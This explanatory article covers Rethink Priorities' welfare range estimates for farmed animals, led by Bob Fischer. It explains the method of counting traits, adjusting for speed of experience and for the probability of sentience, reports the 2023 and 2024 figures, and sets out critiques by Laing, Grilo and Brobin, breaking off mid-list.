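# Bob Fischer and Rethink Priorities' welfare range estimates for animals

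## What a welfare range is and why the project set out to estimate it, 2020 to 2022

A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have at a given time. In January 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, published estimates of the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species, from pigs to silkworms, each as a fraction of the human range. The central estimate was 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp. Roughly, these figures are estimates of how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be compared with a person's. They are meant to help someone with a fixed budget compare a programme for hens with one for children.

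Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University, led the work. He was a senior research manager at Rethink Priorities when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him about it for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He told her that he had no strong prior commitment to animal rights. He has written a book defending meat eating, and he expected larger gaps between humans and other animals than his team found.

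### Why anyone needs a common unit

Charities that work on human health share a measure called the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is the loss of the equivalent of one year of healthy human life, through early death or years lived with illness. Donors can use DALYs to compare malaria nets with clean water, but not to measure how leaving a cage affects a hen or how a dirty pond affects a shrimp.

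The problem arises among animals too. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2023), the team's journal paper, gives the example of docking piglets' tails and trimming hens' beaks. In both procedures, workers cut and cauterise with heat, which can leave permanently sensitive nerve tumours. A campaigner with money to fight only one of these procedures has no agreed way to choose between them.

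Fischer told Rodriguez that some funders had declined to make the comparison and split their money between causes. Others, he said, had used whatever weight was available, such as an animal's neuron count relative to a human's, or a gut feeling.

Jason Schukraft, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, took up the problem in 2020 in a series of five reports. *How to Measure Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status* (Schukraft 2020) reviewed surveys of how people value animals relative to humans, and cast doubt on such intuitive judgements. When the blogger Scott Alexander polled 50 people, the median respondent valued one human as highly as 500 chickens. A reader of the blog repeated the poll with 263 people and got a median of 25. Rethink Priorities then asked 490 people, whose answers ranged from full equality to quadrillions of animals per human. One reasonable analysis of those answers supported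 the high figures and another supported the low ones. Schukraft thought experts might do no better, because people favour animals with fur and big eyes, and nobody can check such judgements against a known answer.

Schukraft preferred a slower approach, which was to list the traits that philosophers think bear on welfare, find measurable proxies for them, and search the scientific literature species by species. He estimated that this would take 5,000 to 7,000 hours of work. Rethink Priorities launched the Moral Weight Project in May 2021, and its team took this approach, completing most of the research by October 2022. In the book that followed, *Weighing animal welfare*, Fischer (2024) describes the project as a 20-month interdisciplinary collaboration.

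### Buckets of different sizes

Fischer compares animals to a row of buckets and welfare to the water in them. Some animals may be larger buckets than others. An individual's *capacity for welfare* is the size of the bucket over a whole life, which is the individual's welfare range multiplied by lifespan. Welfare range and capacity for welfare describe the animal, while a *moral weight* is the factor a decision-maker uses to make a benefit to an animal comparable with a benefit to a human.

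Getting from the description to the weight takes moral assumptions, and Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* lists four. One is utilitarianism, the view that people ought to bring about as much welfare as they can. Another is that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity move welfare equally far in opposite directions. The remaining two do most of the work:

- *Hedonism* is the view that welfare consists only of valenced experiences, meaning experiences that feel good or bad. It tells the researchers what to look for, namely the intensity of pleasure and pain. Knowledge or friendship counts only so far as it feels good.
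- *Unitarianism* is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. It rules out any extra multiplier for being human.

If both assumptions hold, an animal's moral weight is its capacity for welfare. Over a fixed period, such as a year in a barn, lifespan doesn't matter, so moral weight depends only on the welfare range. Without the assumptions, the figures are estimates of how intense an animal's good and bad feelings can be relative to a human's, which Fischer later called "something more modest" in *New Open Access Book*.

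Unitarianism doesn't imply that all lives are equal. Peter Singer, its best-known defender, thinks a human dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse would, because the human understands and anticipates more. But humans don't necessarily have the widest welfare range. In Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, Schukraft points out that a dog at the vet doesn't know why it is in pain or when the pain will stop, and that animals which learn less easily may need stronger pain signals to learn at all. He still thought it more likely that complex minds widen the range.

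The team also had to set end points for the scale. It put the top of the human range at the average welfare of an average person in full health, well short of ecstasy, because that is the state a DALY measures. The bottom is the negative of that number. Fischer has called this symmetry controversial and said the team adopted it only to simplify. If average welfare in full health is +50, the bottom is −50, and any agony worse than that falls outside the scale. Although the team often speaks of "peak intensities", the end points mark out a normal range.

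### From a hen's cage to a DALY

The project illustrates the conversion with invented numbers. In its example, human welfare ranges from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5, so the hen's range is 10% of the human one. A hen in a conventional cage is at −2.5, halfway from zero to her minimum. In a cage-free barn she is at −1.25, a quarter of the way down. Moving from the cage to the barn therefore improves her welfare by 1.25 units, or 25% of the distance between zero and her minimum.

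Averting one DALY secures the positive half of the human range for a year, or 50 units. The hen's gain is therefore 1.25/50, which comes to the same thing as

0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 DALYs per hen per year.

At that rate, forty hens out of cages for a year match one year of healthy human life.

The original has 2.25% at one step where it should have 2.5%. The project's introductory post has an earlier version of the example, with an answer of 0.0125. That answer is half as large because the DALY framework allows no states worse than death. All 100 units of the human range therefore lie above zero in that version, and the same 1.25 units make up a smaller share of a healthy year.

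The hen's zero point matters as well. If her range is still 10 units wide but runs from −9 to 1, she can suffer far more than she can enjoy, though her welfare range is still 10% of the human one. A quarter of the negative part is now 2.25 units, and 2.25/50 = 0.045 DALYs, nearly double the symmetrical answer. (Rethink Priorities prints 0.225 for a similar hen set against a human range of 0 to 100, but 2.25/100 is 0.0225.) So two people can agree on the welfare range and still disagree by nearly a factor of two about the value of a reform. They also need an estimate of how badly off a caged hen is, which the project left to others.

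### Three chickens and one person

A welfare range concerns what an animal can feel at a given moment, so a comparison of whole lives must also account for lifespan. Fischer therefore rejects the idea that a range of about 0.33 for chickens means three chickens equal one human. In Rethink Priorities' example, an animal with a range of 0.5 lives 10 years and a human lives 80, so the animal's capacity for welfare is 0.5 × 10/80 = 0.0625, or one sixteenth, of the human's. With a range of 0.33 and the same lifespan, it would be about one twenty-fourth.

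The range also doesn't measure how well an animal is faring. If a hen's welfare can run from −16.5 to 16.5 and a human's from −50 to 50, a slightly hungry hen who is 5% of the way from zero to her minimum is less than one unit below zero, while a person halfway to the human minimum is 25 units below.

The three-to-one ratio does follow in one narrow case. If hens and a human each suffer for an hour, equally far down their own scales, then under the project's moral assumptions three hens' suffering weighs about as much as one person's. Rodriguez put this to Fischer in nearly those terms. Fischer didn't dispute it, though he said he wasn't comfortable with it either, and he asked whether 300 hours of chicken suffering per human hour would really feel much better. The range estimate only determines how many hens outweigh a person, because the commitment to adding welfare up means that some number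 will at any exchange rate.

### Readers who value more than pleasure

Few people who value achievement, knowledge or love for their own sake accept hedonism. Fischer's best argument for it is that if you keep asking why something is good, the answers tend to end in how it makes someone feel. He says he is divided, and he acknowledges the force of the experience machine objection, that many people would refuse to plug into an imaginary device that gave them every experience they wanted while they accomplished nothing.

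People can accept the project's reply without being hedonists. In Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, Fischer tries to limit how much goods other than pleasure could matter by imagining Tortured Tim, who has friends, love, knowledge and meaningful work but is in extreme pain. Fischer judges that Tim is badly off on balance. Suppose pleasure and pain run from −50 to 50 and Tim is at −50. If his other goods still leave him below zero, they are worth less than 50, and adding them extends the range from 100 units to at most 150.

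Fischer then raises the cap twice. First, torture may rob Tim of some goods, such as autonomy. If only half of them survive and that half is worth less than 50, the full set is worth less than 100, and the range could reach 200. Second, there may be bads other than pain, such as being violated. If these are as large as the goods, the range reaches 300, three times its hedonic part. An animal that can have none of these extra goods and bads keeps its old range while the human's triples, so a chicken's figure of 0.10 drops to about 0.03. The team therefore claims that rejecting hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two thirds, "but not by much more than that".

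The experience machine does not undermine this cap. On the tripled scale, a person can gain up to 50 units from pleasure and up to 100 from everything else, so a modest life with 10 units from pleasure and 50 from other goods is better than one with only 50 units of simulated pleasure.

A reader who gives great weight to love or achievement has two better replies. One is to deny the verdict on Tim. Fischer met a man at a university talk who found it obvious that Tim has one of the better lives, and for him the argument sets no ceiling. The other is to accept the verdict but question the arithmetic. The argument assumes that half of Tim's goods survive, based on an imagined list of ten equally valuable items. Someone may think that agony leaves a person only a fifth of the value of love, thought and work. That fifth is still worth less than 50, but the full set could then be worth up to about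 250. If the corresponding bads are equally large, the whole welfare range is about six times its hedonic part, and the published chicken figure of 0.332 would fall to about 0.055. If only a tenth survives, the range is about eleven times its hedonic part and the chicken figure would fall to about 0.03.

So two thirds is too low as a general limit on the cut. Fischer's post ends by allowing a factor of ten "just to be cautious", and that 90% cut is the safer figure to use. The larger cut may not change many decisions. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, once estimated that corporate campaigns for chickens do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as top global health charities if a chicken's year counts the same as a human's. Dividing by ten still leaves them doing about 1,000 times as much good. In academic philosophy, Pummer (2017) makes a related argument for hedonism, based on lives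 that are lopsided between pleasure and the other supposed goods.

### Readers who count human welfare for more

The rival to unitarianism is hierarchicalism, the view that a unit of welfare matters more when it belongs to a being of higher moral status. Its leading defender, the philosopher Shelly Kagan, argues that the features that make someone matter morally, such as the capacity for rational choice, come in degrees, and that those who have more of them should count for more unless there is a special reason otherwise.

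Kagan also compares a thriving mouse, whose welfare is 9 out of a possible 10, with a human who is faring poorly, at 10 out of a possible 100. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off, and counts mouse and human welfare alike, has to help the mouse first, because 9 is less than 10. Kagan finds that impossible to take seriously, and weights welfare by status to avoid it. The argument has less force against Fischer's team because they assume utilitarianism, which adds welfare up and gives the worse off no special priority.

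In the hen example, a moral status of 0.1 would reduce 0.025 DALYs to 0.0025, so it would take four hundred hens rather than forty to add up to one DALY. The team concedes that some discount would be reasonable if unitarianism is false. It argues that hierarchicalism, which many people accept, is "very hard to defend", but offers little support beyond citing the critical reviews of Kagan's book.

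In his 2020 report, Schukraft also argues that if humans have a greater capacity for welfare, they can already receive larger benefits, so giving them higher moral status because of that capacity risks counting it twice. Status that rises with mental sophistication is also hard to reconcile with the common belief that babies and people with severe cognitive impairments count as much as anyone else. Kagan can reduce this conflict by sorting beings into a few broad tiers, perhaps six. Schukraft asks in reply how much more each tier counts than the one below it, twice as much or ten times. For a funder comparing hens with people, the answer would matter as much as the welfare range.

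## How the January 2023 estimates were calculated

Nobody can directly measure how intense a hen's pain is compared with a person's. Even in humans, researchers rely on behaviour, bodily changes and what people tell them. Fischer's team therefore looked for traits that might go with more intense feelings, estimated how many each species has, and divided that number by the human total. They then adjusted the result for how fast the animal may experience time and for the chance that it feels anything at all.

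### Ninety traits in eleven species

The team chose its traits by asking what pleasure and pain are for. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* lists three main theories. Pleasure and pain may represent what matters for an animal's survival and reproduction, provide a common currency for choosing between options, or help the animal learn. Each theory suggests abilities to look for, and the team settled on over 90 *proxies*, observable traits that serve as indirect evidence. They include parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and reversal learning, which means switching to another response when one stops bringing a reward.

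Philosophers, comparative psychologists, entomologists, fish welfare researchers, an animal welfare scientist and a vet searched the literature published up to August 2022 for evidence of each trait in each species. They planned to spend an hour on each search but often spent two or three. If nobody had studied a trait in a species, they looked for studies of its family, then its order. They recorded whether the species had the trait as "likely no", "lean no", "lean yes" or "likely yes", or as "unknown" if they found nothing relevant.

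A consistency check showed that reviewers had held pigs to a higher standard than honey bees on transitive inference (working out that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), so the team changed the pigs' "lean no" to "lean yes". Fresh reviewers rechecked 15% of the traits for each species. They changed a few unknowns to "lean yes" but never reversed a yes or a no. The judgments are therefore fairly repeatable, but Rethink Priorities concedes that it has no independent way to check whether the traits track the intensity of feeling.

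The evidence had the largest gaps for invertebrates and for emotional traits. Emotional traits would matter a great deal if feelings add up, so that extreme pain plus extreme shame is worse than extreme pain alone. The team doubts that feelings add up this way, since extreme pain may block all other feelings, but it gave the possibility some weight.

### From judgments to a score

Laura Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical report, describes the simulation that turned these judgments into numbers. For each trait, the program picks a random probability from the range for that judgment, then uses it to mark the trait present or absent. It does this 10,000 times per species. Traits that the team was confident about count five times as much as the rest, and humans are treated as having every trait.

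Take an invented animal and only five traits, with invented weights and judgments:

| Trait | Kind | Weight | Judgment | Probability band | Result of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental care | emotional | 5 | likely yes | 0.75 to 1 | present |
| Trading off pain against reward | cognitive | 5 | lean yes | 0.5 to 0.75 | absent |
| Navigation | cognitive | 1 | likely yes | 0.75 to 1 | present |
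| Reversal learning | cognitive | 1 | lean no | 0.25 to 0.5 | absent |
| Anxiety-like behaviour | emotional | 1 | unknown | 0 | absent |

In this run the animal scores 5 + 1 = 6. A human scores 13, so the simplest estimate of the animal's welfare range is 6/13, or 0.46. Over thousands of runs the average would be about 0.67, because the animal has the second trait in most runs.

The simulation sets "unknown" to zero, as in the last row, even though the reviewers defined it as a 50% chance that the animal has the trait. "Lean no" gets between 0.25 and 0.5, so if someone studied anxiety in this animal and found weak evidence against it, the animal's score would go up. The rule can matter a lot when a heavily weighted trait is rated "unknown". If nobody had studied trade-offs in the invented animal, its average would be 0.43, compared with 0.66 if the simulation treated every "unknown" as 50%.

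Duffy acknowledges that setting unknowns to zero probably makes several estimates too low, but the team defends it as a way to avoid tilting the results in favour of animals. There is also a bias in the other direction, because scientists tend to study traits they expect to find and journals prefer positive results, so the review found very few clear negatives. Rethink Priorities calls this a good objection and would accept a discount of perhaps 25% to 50% for it, but not 90%. Neither bias affects all species equally. Setting unknowns to zero lowers the estimates for the least studied animals most, so part of the gap between pigs and shrimp reflects how much scientists have studied each.

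Scoring traits as present or absent also hides differences of degree. Hens and humans both care for their young, and get the same credit for it. The team saw no way to grade parental care without introducing a bias towards humans, but it accepts that finer measures could change the results considerably. For example, shrimp might reach only the second of ten levels of reversal learning.

### Eight ways to turn traits into a range

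A count of traits doesn't settle how much wider one animal's range is than another's. An earlier report by Rethink Priorities (2020) had found that some aspects of cognitive sophistication seem to widen the range of intensity while others seem to narrow it. The team therefore used eight models, which differ in the traits they count and in the formula they apply to the total:

- The *qualitative* model is the simple ratio above, 6/13 or 0.46. A *high-confidence* version counts only the heavily weighted traits, which gives 5/10 or 0.5.
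- A *cubic* model raises both totals to the third power before dividing. The invented animal drops to 216/2,197, or about 0.10. An animal with 90% of the human total keeps a range of 0.73, while one with 30% falls to 0.03.
- The *higher-lower pleasures* model follows John Stuart Mill's idea that sophisticated minds have access to better pleasures. It favours humans, yet it still puts pigs between 0.23 and 0.49.
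- The *undiluted experience* model runs the other way. A dog that sees its owner packing a suitcase can't calm itself with the thought that the owner will be back on Sunday. If thinking dilutes feeling, simpler minds may feel things more strongly.

The undiluted experience model divides an animal's total for emotional traits by its total for cognitive traits. In the run above, the invented animal has 5 points for emotion and 1 for cognition, a ratio of 5. A human has 6 and 7, a ratio of 0.86, so the animal's welfare range is nearly six times the human one. If the program had drawn the trade-off trait as present, the animal's ratio would have been 0.83 and its welfare range 0.97 times the human one.

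With dozens of traits the swings are smaller, but the model still produces a long tail of high values, and the published estimates above 1 come from it. Another objection to the model is that a talent for calming oneself may change how much a person typically suffers without changing how much they could suffer. Similarly, someone with a cabinet full of painkillers will usually suffer less than someone without one, but can suffer just as much if the cabinet is locked.

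The team built four other models but left them out of the estimates. The equality model gives every sentient animal the same welfare range as humans, and the team thought critics could accuse the model of unfairly favoring animals. The quantitative model needed measurements that mostly don't exist. The grouped proxy model and a model based on just-noticeable differences (the smallest changes an animal can detect) relied on assumptions that the project didn't otherwise make.

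### Adjusting for the speed of experience

If an animal's experience runs faster than a person's, a minute of pain may contain more suffering for the animal. As evidence of faster experience, the team used critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Some animals still see a flicker at rates where humans see a constant glow.

Schukraft had put the chance that morally relevant differences in the speed of experience exist at about 70%, and the chance that flicker-fusion frequency roughly tracks them at about 40%. Multiplied together, these give the adjustment a weight of 28%. If the invented animal's frequency is 1.5 times the human one, its range grows by a factor of

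0.72 + 0.28 × 1.5 = 1.14,

which takes the simple estimate from 0.46 to 0.53. The effect is modest, but it changes what the number means. How much experience fits into a minute is a different thing from how intense the experience is, and the published figures combine the two.

### Adjusting for the chance of sentience

Everything so far assumes that the animal is sentient. The last adjustment multiplies the range by the probability that it is.

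Duffy began with estimates that three Rethink Priorities researchers, Marcus Davis, Daniela Waldhorn and Peter Wildeford, had made in 2019, and gave each researcher equal weight. The program then updated this starting probability, or prior, using another set of traits. Some behaviour that looks like evidence of sentience, such as simple conditioning, also happens unconsciously in people. So the program compared the animal's trait total with the total for unconscious processes in humans:

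updated probability = prior × (animal's total ÷ unconscious human total)^(1/4).

If the two totals are equal, the probability does not change. Suppose the invented animal has a prior of 0.5 and half the unconscious human total. Its probability of sentience falls to 0.42, and its simple estimate falls from 0.53 to 0.22. With an exponent of 1/2, the probability would have been 0.35, and with 1/6, it would have been 0.45. Duffy calls the choice of exponent somewhat arbitrary and thinks either of these alternatives would be equally justified.

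An exponent of 1/4 keeps the final probabilities close to the priors. An animal's probability halves only if its total is as low as a sixteenth of the unconscious human total. The final probabilities therefore mostly reflect the judgments of three people in 2019. Those three hadn't assessed every species, so the estimates use the crab prior for carp and salmon, the cow prior for pigs, the fruit fly prior for black soldier flies, and the earthworm prior for silkworms. The sentience study didn't cover shrimp, so their probability is the crab prior with no update.

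Each published figure is a welfare range multiplied by the probability that the animal is sentient, which suits a donor who wants to maximise expected welfare. This figure can differ from the median of the animal's actual welfare range, which would be zero for carp because the project estimates that they are more likely than not to feel nothing. Readers who disagree with the probabilities can substitute their own, though Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for going below 30% for the four vertebrates or 1% for the invertebrates.

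### The published results

To combine the models, Duffy drew 10,000 values from a mixture of all eight plus a ninth, which sets an animal's welfare range equal to its neuron count divided by a human's. Each model had a one-ninth chance of supplying each value. These are the results that Rethink Priorities published, with Duffy's median probabilities of sentience in the last column:

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Probability of sentience |
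|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.973 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.904 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.775 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.328 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.422 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.327 |
| Crayfish | 0 | 0.038 | 0.491 | 0.327 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.311 (crab prior) |
| Crabs | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 | 0.308 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.218 |
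| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.039 |

Many readers objected to bees scoring above salmon, which Rethink Priorities also finds implausible. The organization replied that the two ranges overlap heavily, that bees are impressive, that people may be biased towards vertebrates, and that it knew of no principled way to correct the scores.

The last column suggests a simpler explanation. Dividing each median by the probability of sentience gives about 0.17 for both bees and salmon, though this check is rough because medians don't divide exactly. The two species therefore score about the same on traits. Bees have the higher estimate because the team thought they were more likely to be sentient than crabs, and it used its crab prior for salmon.

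Silkworms score less than a sixth as much as black soldier flies, but nearly all of that gap disappears without the earthworm prior. If carp were given the chickens' probability of sentience, their median would be about 0.25 instead of 0.089. The borrowed prior accounts for more of that gap than the shortage of research on fish, which the team suspects is largely responsible for their low scores. For anyone confident that fish feel pain, a much higher figure than the published one would be appropriate.

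### Neuron counts and the bottom of the range

The interval for pigs runs from 0.005 to 1.031, so the high end is about 200 times the low end. One reader complained that the low end would justify smaller cages and the high end would justify pushing a grandmother downstairs to save a pig.

The low end of the estimates comes from the neuron-count model. This model supplies a ninth of the draws (11%), and its values are far below nearly all the others, so the lowest 5% consists almost entirely of its output. Including it lowers the pigs' 5th percentile from 0.199 to 0.005, which is the number of neurons in a pig divided by the number in a human. The medians change much less. In the technical report, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, adding neuron counts lowers the median from 0.565 to 0.512 for pigs and from 0.368 to 0.327 for chickens.

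If neuron counts were the only measure, a chicken's welfare range would be less than a hundredth of the published median, because a chicken has about 0.24% as many neurons as a person. Adam Shriver, a philosopher who did much of the project's conceptual work, argued that neuron counts shouldn't be the sole proxy, though they might have a place beside others. People who favour neuron counts often reason that more neurons mean more intelligence and that more intelligence means more moral weight. Shriver doubts both steps, and finds no good evidence that extra neurons make feelings more intense.

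Rethink Priorities gave neuron counts this weight partly because many people in its audience take them seriously, and it describes the weight as "a kind of compromise with community credences". The 5th percentiles in the table therefore don't reliably show how low the team thought the true values might be.

### Means, medians and shrimp

The undiluted experience model has a similar influence at the top of the range, where it matters more in practice. In the technical report, the mean and median for chickens are nearly equal, at 0.326 and 0.327. For shrimp, the median is 0.029 but the mean is 0.19, more than six times as high, because a minority of very large values pulls it up. One chicken's welfare range therefore equals that of about eleven shrimp when the medians are used, but fewer than two when the means are used.

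Donors who maximise expected value would normally use the mean, but Fischer recommended the medians because extreme values skew the means. Duffy defended this as a quick way to allow for doubts that the simulation leaves out, including doubts about whether the undiluted experience model is any good, but admitted that it wasn't very rigorous. It seems a reasonable stopgap, but the doubt is about one model, so it would be cleaner to give that model less weight. Using medians instead of means greatly lowers the estimate for shrimp but doesn't lower the estimate for chickens.

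If the undiluted experience model is right, it is presumably right for both shrimp and pigs. But comparing the two species by sampling their distributions independently will sometimes pair a shrimp estimate from that model with a pig estimate from the neuron-count model, and no single theory supports that combination. Sampling both estimates from the same model each time avoids this, though Fischer worried that it treats rough formulas as if they were rival theories, one of which must be true.

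### What the team itself believed

Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders, and the best available. The simulation captures uncertainty about traits, sentience and the choice among nine models, but not about whether counting traits is a sensible method in the first place. The team stated its considered views separately, and more loosely. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it gave

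- a 70% chance that none of the vertebrates it studied has a welfare range more than double that of any other,
- a 65% chance that the ranges of humans and these vertebrates are within a factor of ten of one another, and
- a 60% chance that the ranges of all the invertebrates it studied are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates.

The second figure rests on the argument that human abilities evolved from precursors that other animals share, and that most of what is special about human minds adds variety to feelings without making them stronger. Under hedonism, only the strength counts. The team still gave a 35% chance that the gap between humans and at least one of these vertebrates is more than tenfold. It thought better research on the proxies could change the estimates substantially. For instance, the scores would have to change if having a self-concept turned out to matter ten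 times as much as parental care.

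## The revised estimates of 2024 and the dispute over the method

*Weighing Animal Welfare*, published by Oxford University Press in 2024 and free to read online, gives new welfare range estimates. Fischer says the basic method is the same. His team still counted each animal's traits, compared the total with a human's and multiplied by the probability of sentience. But the team cut the number of models from nine to three, and the estimates for small animals rose sharply.

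### Three models instead of nine

James Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, describes the three models:

- The *equality* model gives every species the human welfare range.
- The *neurophysiological* model combines an animal's total number of neurons, the number in the structures that process sensory information, and how densely the neurons are packed.
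- The *simple additive* model counts how many of 48 traits the animal has.

The additive model gets 60% of the weight, the neurophysiological model 30% and the equality model 10%. Vasco Grilo, who has written at length about the estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes these weights in the comments on Nick Laing's *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* (2024). He objects that the book seems to spend only one line on them.

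Suppose an animal has a range of 0.3 on the additive model and 0.001 on the neurophysiological one. If it is sentient, its average range is

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28,

and with a 50% chance of sentience the final figure is 0.14. The equality model supplies more than a third of the total despite its small weight. The neurophysiological model supplies almost nothing, so the answer would barely change if that model's figure were a hundred times lower.

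The equality model also sets a floor for the mean. If the model has weight *w* and the other models average *m*, the mean is *w* + (1 − *w*)*m*. Since *m* can't be negative, the mean can't fall below *w*. With *w* at 0.1, even the simplest animal gets at least a tenth of the human range before the adjustment for sentience. An animal with a 20% chance of being sentient gets at least 0.02 after the adjustment. Medians have no such floor, and a model with a tenth of the weight usually moves them only a little.

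In 2023 the team left out the equality model because critics might say it unfairly favoured animals. Fischer's book includes the model with a 10% weight, although one chapter rejects the philosopher Tatjana Višak's arguments for equal welfare ranges. The weight is consistent with that chapter, since a view can be true even if the known arguments for it fail.

### How far the numbers moved

Grilo compared six of the book's means with the 2023 medians in the discussion under *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (Grilo 2025). The table adds the 2023 means from Duffy's technical report. All the figures include the probability of sentience.

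| Species | 2023 median | 2023 mean | 2024 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.349 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.073 |

Grilo calculated that the estimates are 8.7 times as high as before for shrimp, 5.6 times for black soldier flies and 2.7 times for carp, but these ratios compare means with medians. The mean estimates rose by a factor of 1.4 for shrimp and carp and 1.7 for black soldier flies, and fell by nearly a quarter for octopuses.

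The increase still applies to anyone who followed Fischer's 2023 advice to use the medians. Grilo reports that the book's means and medians don't differ much, so the shrimp median must have risen several-fold. Using the book's means, a chicken's welfare range is about one and a half times a shrimp's, down from eleven times.

One reader suggested that the team had raised its probabilities of sentience for shrimp and flies. But the equality model can add at most 0.10 to the mean for shrimp, whatever the probability, so at least 0.17 of the new figure must come from the other two models, probably mostly from counting traits. The new estimates no longer use the cubic model, which had pushed estimates for animals with few traits towards zero.

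Silkworms, which had the lowest estimate in 2023, are also missing because the book gives no figures for larvae. Duffy has explained that Fischer originally included them to see what the model implied, not because he thought the model applied to them.

In the same discussion, Fischer told Grilo, "What we stand behind now is really just what we published in the book." But he said the team is sceptical of its precise numbers and has long encouraged people to look at orders of magnitude. His web page for the book calls the results "tentative, proof-of-concept".

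### Whether the team's choices favoured animals

Laing, who runs a human welfare organisation, argued that the team had made four choices that favoured animals: it recruited researchers sympathetic to animals, assumed hedonism, gave neuron counts little weight, and treated an animal that shows anxiety as having as much of it as a human who does. Laing guessed that choices less favourable to animals could have lowered the 2023 medians by a factor of 5 to 500. For chickens, the median would then be between 0.0007 and 0.07.

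Fischer replied to Laing that what matters is whether the choices were wrong, not whom they favour. He named three that lowered the estimates for animals. The team ignored abilities that humans lack, such as sensing magnetic fields, treated unstudied traits as absent, and included neuron measures that it thinks exaggerate the differences between species. Laing doubted that any of these would change the results more than twofold.

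The arithmetic supports Fischer on neuron counts. He pointed out that putting 20% of one's credence on animals having no welfare range would lower the estimates by only 20%. Laing guessed that giving neurons more weight might cut the estimates by a factor of between 1.5 and 5. When the models are averaged, a fivefold cut requires giving about 80% of the weight to a model that yields almost zero, and few people who want neurons to count for more want to give them that much weight.

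Grilo accepted the arithmetic but objected to the weights. Suppose someone asks seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance, and 60% choose the correct exponent of −2, 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200. The average is −45.2, which is absurd, because the children had no grounds for their answers. The example is a good reason not to treat the weights of 60, 30 and 10 as measured quantities. It doesn't show which way the weights are wrong, because nobody knows the correct answer for welfare ranges.

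In *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* (2025), Laing proposes a new project that includes sceptics about animal sentience and excludes everyone who worked on the first. That would be a useful test, since a single team used its judgment to set the list of traits, the model weights and the probabilities of sentience.

Laing's point about anxiety is harder to answer. A human's fear may be stronger than a shrimp's even if both count as fear. The economist Philip Trammell, whom Laing quotes, suggests that equally intense experiences can also differ in size, perhaps as warmth felt all over in a bath differs from warmth felt in one hand. Fischer answered that any discount needs a principle behind it, because otherwise people will discount whatever they already care less about.

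### Problems with counting traits

Brobin, writing after the book, similarly objected that the additive model counts both bonobos and shrimp as social, though bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Brobin also repeated the worry about gaps in the research and questioned whether some of the traits belong on the list, since anxiety, for example, might crowd out other feelings instead of widening the welfare range.

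The scores also depend on the length of the list. Brobin suspects that 5,000 traits would give very different results from 48, because sophisticated animals have many more narrow abilities. For example, a shrimp with 24 of the 48 traits would score 0.5, but if it had only a tenth of the next 4,952, its score would fall to about 0.10. The team can partly defend its list because it chose traits for their connection to pleasure and pain, and most narrow abilities have none. But the theories it used are loose enough that another team could defend a much longer or shorter list.

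Brobin also notes that a different formula would greatly change the results. If traits multiply each other's effects, an animal with 30% of the human total should get much less than 30% of the human range. This objection applies more strongly to the book than to the 2023 estimates, because those gave the cubic model a ninth of the weight.

Grilo also found a quirk that has the opposite effect. One of the 2023 models counted 37 traits equally, and the simulation gave a trait rated "likely no" an average probability of 12.5%. Each such rating therefore adds 0.125/37, or 0.0034 of the human range, to an animal's score before any adjustment for sentience or the speed of experience. An animal that reviewers thought likely to lack all 37 traits would get 0.125. The scoring system therefore can't give a well-studied animal a very small value.

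Fischer agreed with all the limitations Brobin identified and called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He said that filling the gaps in research would raise the figures for fish and flies, while grading traits by degree would lower some estimates. He left the net effect open, and it probably varies by species. Pigs and chickens have fewer gaps to fill, so their figures have more room to fall than to rise, while the figures for flies could move in either direction.

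### The default of small differences

If nobody should trust the models on their own, the estimates need other support. Fischer told Brobin that this support comes from two background views. The first is that differences between species are probably small if hedonism is true. The second is that, under this much uncertainty, researchers should use the approach that minimises differences they can't justify.

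Fischer argues for the first view in *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*. He imagines that the project had found chickens and humans to have the same welfare range, and asks whether that alone would be evidence of a mistake. Some people would object because the result implies moving a lot of money to animals. Fischer replies that they should blame utilitarianism, which would have radical implications even if the ranges differed a lot. He adds that nobody would deny that people are dying of preventable diseases on the ground that admitting it creates a duty to help.

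Other people find it incredible that a chicken could hurt as much as they do. Fischer replies that nobody has ever been able to check this intuition and that it is easily distorted. People may confuse the variety of human feelings with their intensity. Losing a friend is terrible, for example, but at any given moment it may hurt no more than a broken limb. Fischer also cites a 2011 experiment in which Bratanova and colleagues told participants about a marsupial from Papua New Guinea. Participants who had read hints that people hunt it for food thought it less likely to be capable of suffering.

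He then goes through the three theories of what pleasure and pain are for:

- If pain represents threats to survival, a cleverer animal might only perceive finer grades of it. One species could distinguish 99 grades below its worst pain and another only three, with the worst pain equally bad for both.
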